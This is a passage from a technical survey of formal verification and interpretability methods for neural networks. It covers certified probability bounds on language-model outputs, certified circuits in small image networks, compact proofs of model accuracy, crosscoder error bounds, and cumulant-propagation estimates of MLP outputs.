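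Other methods have the same asymmetry. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones. Each one they find raises a proven lower bound on the probability of harm. This gave small positive bounds for prompts on which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. Such a search can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER*.

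### Manufacturing plans

Spieker and colleagues first applied the method to a small transformer that plans manufacturing processes. Its input describes a part by six features, such as geometry and surface finish, and these features can combine to describe 7,840 possible parts. Its output is a sequence of operations such as milling and grinding. They had eight versions of the transformer, trained on between 1% and 70% of the parts.

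In the table below, accuracy is the share of test parts for which the model gives the reference plan when it always chooses the most likely token. Success mass is the total probability of the complete plans in a part's chain, averaged over the test parts. Ordering coverage is the share of test parts for which the chain proves that a plan sampled from the model has at least a 0.90 probability of being correctly ordered.

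| Training data | Accuracy | Mean success mass | Ordering coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| 5% | 96.1% | 0.629 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.252 |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.576 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.922 | 0.705 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.971 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 1.000 |

The last five versions are indistinguishable by accuracy, but their chains differ. At 15% of the data, an average of 9.3% of the probability was still in the low-probability sink, compared with 2.6% at 70%. Someone who samples plans from the model instead of always taking the most likely token has more reason to worry about the 15% version.

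The ordering rule requires exactly one shaping operation, followed by any secondary operations and then any finishing ones. Coverage rose from 0.252 with 10% of the data to 0.971 with 30%. Because each part's value is a lower bound, the true share of test parts that meet the 0.90 standard could be higher but not lower.

From 10% of the data onwards, the chains contained no misordered plans, so for every part the probability of a correctly ordered plan was the success mass. Coverage rose because more of the model's probability moved to plans likely enough for the chain to keep, so the chains do not show that the model learned the ordering rule over this range. The low coverage at 10% means that the method could prove little about most parts, and the model may already have been ordering their operations correctly.

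The same reasoning applies to *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more random as it increases. For the 30% and 70% versions, coverage stayed at 0.97 or more up to a temperature of 1.0 and dropped sharply at 1.3. Spieker and colleagues call temperatures up to 1.0 the "certified safe envelope". They attribute the drop to more probability falling below the threshold, so the drop marks the limit of what can be proved with the chain, not necessarily the point where plans become misordered.

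A plan can be correctly ordered and still be wrong. Spieker and colleagues used the chains to calculate the results of drawing ten plans per part from the 1% version at a temperature of 0.5. The average chance of getting at least one correctly ordered plan was 1.00, but the chance of getting the reference plan was 0.56.

When a chain contains a violation, the program can extract the most likely one. It treats $-\log p$ as the length of a step with probability $p$, so the most probable path is the shortest, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds it. In the 1% version, the most likely misordered plan for one part began with grinding, a finishing operation, and had a probability of 0.35%. An engineer can confirm the violation by reading the plan.

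### Refining the chain

Expanding some of the diverted tokens can narrow a wide interval. Spieker and colleagues adapt *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail where a check shows it is needed. Their program ranks each diverted token by the probability of reaching its state multiplied by the token's probability. It expands the five highest-ranked tokens, runs PRISM again, and repeats until the low-probability sink is small enough or it reaches the round limit.

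In the invented example, "polish" comes first at 0.04, ahead of the five tokens after "cast", which are at 0.018 each. Expanding "polish" reveals the misordered plan. The chain's value for misordered plans rises from 0 to 0.04, while the low-probability sink falls from 0.22 to 0.18 and the upper limit for correctly ordered plans from 0.94 to 0.90.

The gains on the real model were modest. Spieker and colleagues ran five rounds on 50 parts for each version. The median probability in the low-probability sink fell from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version, from 0.163 to 0.120 for the 10% version, and from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% version. The target was 0.001, and at least three quarters of the parts in every version remained well above it.

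Lowering the threshold for individual tokens did not help much either. For the 70% version, lowering it from 0.5% to 0.1% raised the mean success mass from 0.9746 to 0.9747. Even at 0.01%, about 1.9% of the probability stayed in the sink. Spieker and colleagues attribute this remainder to valid alternative plans that are each too unlikely to keep. That is plausible for such an accurate model, but the theorem does not support it, because the program does not determine how the diverted strings would have ended.

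### Molecules

The second study used a transformer with 87 million parameters that generates molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds as text. Its vocabulary has about 2,700 tokens. The prompts were 200 short fragments, such as a single carbon atom. The study used RDKit, a standard chemistry library, to check whether each complete string described a chemically possible molecule. A complete string can fail this check, for example because an atom has too many bonds.

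For 90 of the prompts, the chain contained at least one valid molecule. Over these prompts, the mean probability was 0.248 for complete strings and 0.084 for valid ones. About two thirds of the probability on complete strings therefore went to invalid molecules, which a check for completeness alone would have missed.

That fraction describes only the strings in the chains. The other 0.752 of the probability went to the sinks, so by the theorem, the model's average probability of writing a valid molecule is between 0.084 and 0.836. The upper limit would be lower if some of the diverted strings had already broken a prefix-closed grammar. Truncation at 20 tokens accounts for little of the diverted probability, averaging 0.018 across all 200 prompts.

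Spieker and colleagues write that no valid molecule "is ever produced" for the other 110 prompts. This claim is too strong, for a reason they give themselves when discussing misordered plans. The chains for these prompts contained no valid molecules, but the model could still produce some through the diverted tokens.

### What the interval certifies and what people supplied

The interval comes close to certifying itself. The program accounts for all the probability it leaves out, so a poor chain produces a wide interval instead of a false one. A program that expanded nothing would report an interval from 0 to 1, which is true but uninformative. The chain doesn't need to be compared with fresh data, and anyone who has the model can check the result by running the model on the strings in the chain and repeating the arithmetic. The result still depends on the extraction program and PRISM working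 correctly.

The certificate applies to one set of probabilities, so it does not apply to a model with different weights or a different sampling temperature. Even repeated runs of the same model may differ slightly. Wadhwa and colleagues, whose verifier computes similar intervals, ran it twice with the same settings on 300 prompts, and 3–6 of its verdicts changed because the model returned slightly different probabilities.

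The specification came from people, who supplied the grammar and ordering rule in the manufacturing study and the chemistry checker and prompts in the molecule study. PRISM would have computed an equally exact interval for the opposite ordering rule. The rule also leaves out tool-change costs and competition for machines, so a plan can satisfy it and still be bad. If the grammar rejected plans a factory would accept, the narrower upper bound would be too low as a statement about acceptable plans. Spieker and colleagues do not report coverage for the 200 fragments because the fragments were not a random sample of what chemists might enter.

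An experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues shows that the choice of specification can change the results considerably. They used a trained classifier to decide whether text was toxic, and counted a prompt as risky if they could prove that the model's answer would be toxic more than 10% of the time. Raising the classifier's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one Llama model from 243 to 201 out of 318. The proofs were sound at every cut-off, but they could not show which cut-off matches what people mean by toxic.

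### Larger models and longer outputs

The molecule model was far smaller than a modern chatbot, but its chains still averaged 13,150 states and took about eight minutes each to extract. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, used models with up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, the researchers kept the most likely tokens until these covered a chosen share of the probability or reached a maximum number.

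For Mistral-7B and the opening "The player won because", the study found a probability of 0.0365 that the next five tokens would lean towards male terms and 0.0030 that they would lean towards female terms. The calculation used a chain of about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. The study reports these probabilities without an upper bound. Keeping 80% of the probability at each of five steps can leave as little as 33% of the total, so the chain may have omitted continuations that together hold most of the probability.

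Wadhwa and colleagues scaled their method to models with 70 billion parameters by always expanding the most probable unfinished string. They prove that no other order of expansion resolves every string above a given probability with fewer runs of the model. In tests for insecure code and toxic text, verifying a prompt took about two minutes. In the code test on a 4-billion-parameter model, lowering the cut-off for unresolved strings from 1% to 0.01% took 28 times as many runs and narrowed the average interval from 0.393 to 0.153. Even then, the verifier could not classify 99 of the 300 prompts as either risky or safe.

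These answers were at most 32 tokens long, and length is a harder obstacle than model size. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to every token it writes. After 917 tokens, the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 in 10,000, and the method of Spieker and colleagues would send even that answer to the low-probability sink. Their experiments stopped at 20 tokens.

Good behaviour can be especially hard to certify because there are often many ways to word it. In another test, Wadhwa and colleagues looked at 301 cases in which a reasoning model had decided to refuse a toxic request. In only one case were they able to prove that the answer would be safe. They explain that a refusal can continue in many phrasings, each too unlikely for the verifier to examine.

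For AI agents, the model's token probabilities are not enough to build the chain, because what happens next also depends on the tools and websites the agent uses. Researchers instead fit Markov chains to logs of past runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) groups similar steps into states and estimates the transition probabilities by counting. A state no longer contains the whole history, so the Markov condition may fail, and the method includes statistical tests for this. On seven simulated agent frameworks, the chains predicted the probability of success within a given number of steps with an error of at most 0.053 on runs not used for fitting.

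The choice of states is also an assumption. *ProbGuard* (2025) takes its states from conditions chosen with the help of domain experts, while *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose the abstraction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that ProbGuard attaches probably approximately correct bounds to its warnings. These bounds account for the limited number of logged runs, but collecting more runs will not reveal something that affects safety if the states leave it out.

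## Circuits and mechanistic explanations turned into proofs

A circuit is the subset of a network's components said to produce a particular behaviour. These components may be neurons, attention heads or the filters of an image classifier. Researchers test a circuit by running it while holding every other component at a chosen value, a technique called *patching*. That value may be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. If the network's output on the input being tested barely changes, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on that input.

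The guarantee for a Markov chain extracted from a language model covers a single prompt. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives circuits guarantees that cover infinitely many inputs at once, but only in small image networks.

### Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Their method relies on a neural network verifier. This program takes a network, a region of inputs and an unsafe condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. The verifier computes upper and lower limits for the values in each layer, and splits the problem into smaller cases when the limits are too loose to give a proof.

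A verifier analyses a single network, but checking a circuit's fidelity requires comparing the circuit with the full network. Suppose that, over some region of inputs, the network's and the circuit's scores for "cat" both range from 3 to 7. Those ranges alone would allow a gap of 4, even if the two scores were equal on every image. Hadad and colleagues therefore use what they call a siamese encoding, which joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier can then bound the gap between the two scores directly.

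Write $f_G(z)$ for the network's score for the correct class on image $z$, and $f_C(z)$ for the circuit's. The *input guarantee* is

$$|f_G(z) - f_C(z)| \le \delta$$

for every image $z$ whose pixels all lie within $\varepsilon$ of a reference image. The patched values stay fixed while the image varies.

Under the *patching guarantee*, the circuit instead receives the unchanged reference image, while the patched values range over everything the missing components could produce on nearby images. To check the guarantee, the encoding feeds a nearby image to a full copy of the network and passes those components' values to the circuit.

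A greedy algorithm finds the circuit. It starts with the whole network, for which the guarantee holds trivially, and works from the last layer to the first. It deletes a component whenever the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds without it. If the verifier can prove little about a network, the algorithm returns a large circuit rather than a false certificate.

### What certification added

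Hadad and colleagues compared this algorithm with a version that takes less compute because it checks the gap only on the reference images. They used small networks, with between 8 and 72 components, for four datasets: CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images for steering an aircraft). In the table below, sampled circuits come from the version that checks only the reference images. A sampled circuit counts as robust if the verifier could prove the input guarantee for it afterwards.

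| Dataset | Sampled circuits that were robust | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, certified | Mean time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Each sampled circuit took less than a second to compute. The certified circuits all passed the robustness test because the algorithm keeps only circuits that pass it. The more informative results are that the certified circuits were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, and that most sampled circuits failed under changes to the image too small to notice. However, the sampling method was a weak baseline because it used only three images per circuit. Checking some altered images as well might have caught many of the failures.

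The patching guarantee gave similar results. Depending on the dataset, 38.0–58.0% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero were robust, as were 33.3–63.3% of those found by setting them to average values. These figures exclude cases where the verifier timed out, which made up 31% of the total on CIFAR-10.

People chose several parts of each certificate. The reference points were three correctly classified test images of the same class (for TaxiNet, three images with small prediction errors). The fixed patch values for the input guarantee were zeros. Hadad and colleagues took the radius $\varepsilon$ from earlier verification work or adjusted it to balance circuit size against robustness. On MNIST, 46.0% of the sampled circuits were robust at a radius of 0.005, and none were at 0.05. On TaxiNet, doubling the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 raised the average certified circuit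 to 7.9 of the 8 filters, so it simplified the model very little.

The tolerance $\delta$ was 2.0 for MNIST and applied only to the score of the correct class. A circuit can meet it even if another class overtakes the correct one, so the certificate does not guarantee that the circuit and the network classify images the same way. When Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by half its original margin, 73.0% of the sampled circuits were robust. When they required every class's score to stay within 4.0, 6.0% were. A proof cannot show which of these specifications is right, as with the cut-offs for toxic text.

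In one run, the algorithm deleted every component and the verifier accepted the empty circuit. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case because the guarantee held vacuously. When every component takes its value from a nearby image, the circuit outputs whatever the network outputs on that image. It therefore passes whenever the network's own score varies by less than the tolerance across the region, so the proof is correct but does not show which components matter.

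### Four meanings of minimal

Researchers usually prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate them with a network that takes two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ each |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ each |
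| $v_6$ | 0 |

Equal outputs cancel in pairs, so the full network computes $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it also computes $x_2$ on all four inputs when the deleted components are set to zero.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Deleting some particular component breaks it | $v_1, v_6$ |
| Locally minimal | Deleting any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
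| Subset-minimal | Deleting any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ is locally minimal because deleting either $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone leaves an unmatched $x_1$, although deleting both does no harm. Hadad and colleagues give $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but that circuit is also locally minimal, because deleting any one of the five changes the output.

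The greedy algorithm can therefore delete only $v_6$, whatever order it tries the components in, and further passes would not delete any more. It returns the other five components when one would be enough, even though every check it made was exact.

The problem arises when faithfulness is not *monotonic*, that is, when adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. In the example, the circuit containing only $v_1$ is faithful, but adding $v_2$ makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm always finds a subset-minimal circuit if monotonicity holds. They also prove that monotonicity holds for circuits that must satisfy both the input and patching guarantees, under two conditions. First, the patching region must contain the input region. Second, if some components take their values from one nearby image and the rest from another, a single nearby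 image must be able to produce the same combination.

A real network may not meet the last condition, because the values of different neurons often vary together. If the condition fails, the circuit is still certified as robust, but a certificate of subset-minimality would be invalid.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to prove that a circuit is the smallest faithful one. If deleting some group of components from the full network breaks the guarantee, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. A program can collect many such groups and compute the smallest set that includes a member of each. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tested all groups of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. Some greedy circuits matched the lower bound.

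### Rebuilding a language model so that a solver can check it

Transformers are still hard to verify. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only after training a version with simpler activation functions, removing its normalisation layers, and replacing attention heads in the circuit with short programs that select tokens by identity and position.

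The three-connection circuit decides whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation. A solver verified four properties of the circuit over 1,280 fixed prompts in 66.61 seconds. The circuit makes the same choice as a reference program on every prompt, and changes that Somani had declared irrelevant do not affect that choice. Each connection is necessary for some of the prompts. The choice stays the same when each number in the final internal state changes by up to 0.01. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to prove agreement with the reference program, but only a proof can cover the continuous changes to the internal state.

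The certificate applies to the rebuilt model, not the one originally trained. Somani writes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

An experiment on a model with about 8,000 parameters shows why matching outputs were not enough. Somani replaced an attention head with a program and retrained the model. Its outputs became almost identical to the original's, but the model had learned to bypass the program. An auditor who compared outputs would have credited the program with work that other parts were doing. For the larger model, Somani froze everything except the parameters that read the program's results, so that retraining could not create a new bypass.

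### From an explanation to a bound on accuracy

A certified circuit identifies which components are sufficient, but not how they compute the answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing an explanation of how a network works by using it to prove that the network performs well.

Their proofs have two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that for every network $M$ of the given architecture,

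$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M).$$

The argument covers any setting of the weights, so it only has to be proved once. Running $C$ on a particular network then gives a proven lower bound on that network's accuracy.

$C$ can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation, or it can return 0 without doing any work. A good explanation should allow $C$ to compute a bound close to the true accuracy with a small fraction of the computation needed to run every input. The proof has to assume the worst possible values for any part of the network that the explanation doesn't account for, so an explanation that leaves out something important gives a loose bound.

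### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, each from 0 to 63. Each model had one attention head and no MLPs, the neuron layers that usually follow attention. There are 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The researchers worked out from the weights how these models find the answer. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number gets nearly 500 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 5. Inputs are harder when the numbers are close together. For example, if the input is 49, 50, 49, 49, the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention.

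A proof can check fewer cases by using the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 31, 20. The proof keeps the final 20 fixed because the model gives its answer from that position. If the model answers 50 on every input that combines 50 and 12 before the final 20, and on every input that combines 50 and 31 before it, then it must also answer 50 on the original input. The number of cases therefore grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

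Proofs that need less computation use more of the explanation. Because small numbers receive little attention, a proof can treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and assume the worst case within it. A proof can also find the worst case for each part of the model separately, but the resulting bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes $10y$ to the correct answer's lead and another contributes $-10y$, where $y$ is 0 or 1. The total is always 0, but adding the separate minima gives $0 + (-10) = -10$, because the first minimum uses $y = 0$ and the second uses $y = 1$. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the average of one term into the other before taking the minima, which they call the mean+diff trick.

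| Proof | Mean proven accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified direct path | 63.3% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same with a cruder bound on the simplification error | 0.0003% | $2^{21}$ |

The direct path in the last two rows is the route by which the final number affects the output without passing through attention.

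The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input. On average, it leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times fewer operations than the cubic one, but the accuracy it proves is 25 percentage points lower.

There is some evidence that the bound measures the quality of the explanation. Many of the proofs that need less computation assume that the attention scores vary along a single direction, which corresponds to the size of the number. The same proof gave tighter bounds for trained models that fit this assumption better. In the family of proofs with the clearest trend, how well the model fit the assumption accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

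### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle that Gross and colleagues identified is that worst-case errors compound. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. Replacing the final product with a much simpler matrix causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save more work, but the proof must then allow for the separate errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial.

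If 100 independent errors are each 0.01 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum is typically around 0.1, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for a sum as large as 1. Multiplication can make this gap much wider, because later steps magnify earlier errors.

The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors in a trained network do not line up. If so, understanding the network better would not always shorten the proof. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of typical behaviour, though the result would no longer be a proof.

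### Grading rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used the method to compare explanations. Their networks received two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to output the result of applying one after the other. Two earlier studies had reached inconsistent explanations of how networks do this task. According to one, the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them; according to the other, individual neurons respond to particular families of rearrangements, known as cosets.

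Wu and colleagues found a structure that both studies had missed. Groups of neurons work with small sets of vectors, and each rearrangement only reorders the vectors within a set. In an ideal network of this kind, the correct answer outscores the best wrong answer by the same margin for every pair of inputs, so a single run is enough to find it.

Their verifier takes the network's weights and a file that labels each neuron according to the explanation. It builds the ideal network that the labels describe, computes how far the correct answer's score leads the others in that network, and bounds how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 5 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right on that pair. The proven accuracy is the share of the 14,400 input pairs that pass this test.

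The verifier must return a valid bound whatever the file contains. A false explanation can at most loosen the bound, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the labels.

On 100 networks, the new explanation gave an average bound of 50.4%. About half the networks had bounds near 100%, and most of the others had bounds of 0%. Many of the networks where it failed lacked part of the structure that the explanation requires. Among the 55% of networks without such defects, the average bound was 91.7%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair, and its advantage would grow with the number of rearrangements. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

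These results are good evidence for the new explanation where the bound is high. They also improve on the intervention test in the study that proposed the coset explanation. In that test, changing the networks' internal values had effects consistent with the coset explanation. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the effects went in the same direction.

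A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation. All the networks had the neuron patterns that the coset study described, so its observations were correct but incomplete. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their coset verifier may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, and that turning an informal explanation into a bound is "itself informal, by necessity". In the largest-number task, for example, one simplification of the direct path gave a bound of either 63.3% or 0.0003%, depending on which inequality the researchers used to limit its error.

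The method therefore removes human judgment from only part of the grading. An explanation's bound holds whether or not anyone finds the explanation convincing, and a tight bound is hard to prove with little computation without using some real structure in the network. But an explanation may get a low grade because a person translated it poorly into a proof. A person also has to weigh tightness against computation, because running every input gives a perfect bound with no explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat the amount of computation a proof requires as a measure of the explanation's simplicity, and they recommend compact proofs because the method accounts for both accuracy and simplicity. They add that interpretability researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity, and that different measures can rank explanations differently.

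The specification also limits what the grade means. Both tasks have a known right answer for every input, and both studies weight all inputs equally. A lower bound on accuracy does not explain the errors, so an explanation could get a high grade and still be as uninformative about mistakes as the name-task circuits in GPT-2 small. Most requests to a language model also have no formula for the right answer that a proof could use.

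### Who writes the proof

Jason Gross devised the 102 proof strategies that he and his colleagues used, most of them combinations of a few techniques. The strategies ran without changes on all 151 models, and the researchers also validated the approach on 604 models that took other numbers of inputs. People still had to do the work for each new task and architecture. In these studies people also wrote the arguments that the strategies are sound, though a machine could in principle write them, since they are ordinary mathematics.

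Extending the method to MLP layers required another human insight. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Earlier researchers had explained most of such a network but left its MLP layer as a black box. One study had described the layer by listing its behaviour on every input, which compressed nothing. The 2024 paper interprets the layer as performing numerical integration, adding many small terms to approximate an area. Wu and colleagues report that this interpretation makes it possible to bound the error in linear time.

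*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) presents a method that would not need a new strategy for each task. It starts with a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network that learns one set of features and uses them to reconstruct the target model's internal values at many layers. A program trains the crosscoder, and the same argument then gives a bound on the model's loss, a measure of its error, for any crosscoder.

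The proof works through the model one layer at a time. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a limit on the distance between the real values at layer $l$ and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference, and $\tau_l$ limits the new error that arises in that layer. If every layer could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the limit would reach about 41 after twelve layers. This is the compounding problem again, now in a form that applies to any model.

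Much of the new error comes from features that interact. An MLP neuron responds nonlinearly to the sum of its inputs, so its response to two features together is generally not the sum of its responses to each alone. The proof therefore keeps only the strongest feature at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average.

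The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions. A strong penalty raised the strongest feature's share to 80%, but it increased the reconstruction error by about 20% and, in the model's second layer, roughly halved the performance that the full reconstruction recovered. With a milder penalty, the strongest feature at each neuron alone preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty. These figures are measurements, not proven bounds.

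The recipe removes the need to write a separate proof for each task. It gives informative bounds within a single MLP layer, but the errors of current crosscoders are too large for it to prove anything useful about the whole model's performance. The researchers expect that better ways of dividing up the error would help, but people would still have to find them.

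## Estimates made from activation statistics without a proof

A proof has to allow for every error pointing the same way, even if the errors in a real network mostly cancel. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead want an algorithm that takes a network's weights and returns a best guess about the network's average behaviour, without proving that the guess is close.

Mathematicians often make guesses of this kind. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting the primes between $e^N$ and $e^N + 1000N$, where $N$ is one billion. About one integer in a billion is prime at that size, and the interval contains a trillion integers, so there should be about 1,000 primes. It would be very surprising if there were fewer than 500 or more than 2,000, but proving that the count is in this range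 may take more computation than is feasible.

A *heuristic estimator* $\mathbb{G}$ would automate such reasoning. It takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set $\Pi$ of arguments about it, and returns an estimate $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. It treats two parts of the expression as independent unless an argument connects them.

For example, let $Y$ be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Without any arguments, we treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A proof that the digit from $\sqrt{101}$ is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5 and doesn't change the estimates for the other nineteen digits. Proofs for all twenty digits bring the estimate to 78, the exact answer.

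Nobody has built a general estimator of this kind. For one family of neural networks, however, ARC has a working method called cumulant propagation.

### Carrying statistics through the layers

The method estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) when its inputs are drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. An MLP is a network that alternates between multiplying a vector by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function, such as ReLU, to each entry of the result.

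The abstraction is a list of statistics called *cumulants* for each layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe versions that track cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. With $K = 2$, the program keeps a vector of means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

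1. It starts with the input distribution, for which $\mu = 0$ and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix.
2. At each weight matrix $W$, it replaces $\mu$ with $W\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step adds no error.
3. At each activation function, it treats the incoming values as Gaussian with those means and covariances, and estimates the means and covariances of the outputs.
4. At the end of the network, it returns $\mu$.

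The program never runs the network on an input.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives $0.6X_1 + 0.8X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard Gaussian inputs. This sum has mean 0 and variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which gives an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. The average squared output is 0.5, so the output variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 \approx 0.341$. These values are exact up to rounding because a weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian.

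Suppose a second neuron in the first layer receives $0.8X_1 - 0.6X_2$, which has the same mean and variance as the first neuron's input and is independent of it. The approximation begins in the next layer, where a neuron subtracts one output from the other and applies ReLU. Its input has mean 0 and variance 0.682, so a Gaussian approximation gives an average output of $\sqrt{0.682} \times 0.399 \approx 0.329$. The true average is 0.282. The estimate is 17% too high, partly because both first-layer neurons output zero a quarter of the time, which makes their difference exactly zero, and a Gaussian variable almost never equals zero. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs instead of two, and the central limit theorem makes the sum much closer to Gaussian. Tracking third- and higher-order cumulants corrects for part of the remaining difference.

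### Correcting for repeated indices

Covariances need more care. If the inputs $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ to two neurons are jointly Gaussian, the covariance of their outputs is an infinite sum:

$$\text{Cov}[\phi(Z_i), \phi(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\, a_{i,k}\, a_{j,k}\, \text{Cov}[Z_i, Z_j]^k.$$

The coefficient $a_{i,k}$ depends on the activation function $\phi$ and on the mean and variance of $Z_i$. In a random network of width $n$, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$. Its higher powers are tiny, so the program can keep only the first term. But when $i = j$, the covariance is the neuron's variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the later terms matter.

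For ReLU neurons whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, the first term is a quarter of the input covariance. If two neurons have an input covariance of 0.1, the first term is 0.025, close to the exact output covariance of 0.0258. For a single neuron's output variance, the first term is 0.25, while the exact value is 0.341.

The program therefore computes variances directly, as in the hand calculation, and uses the first term only for pairs of different neurons. At higher orders, it handles repeated indices by also expanding powers of the activation function. If $K$ is odd, it tracks one extra number that summarises part of the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed these corrections, the error no longer shrank as network width increased.

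### A gain of a factor of the width

Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network to estimate an average with a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Each run takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, so the total is proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm achieves an error of the same order in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of about $n$.

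Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a mean squared error of about $1/n^K$. Sampling would need $n^K$ runs to match this, or about $n^{K+2}$ operations. There are $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$, and updating them at a weight matrix takes about $n^{K+1}$ operations. From $K = 3$ upwards, storing them in a factorised form reduces the update to about $n^K$ operations, a factor of $n^2$ fewer than sampling. The theorem guarantees only a factor of $n$ because $K$ must be a whole number, which sometimes makes the algorithm more accurate than the user asked for.

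The theorem has several conditions:

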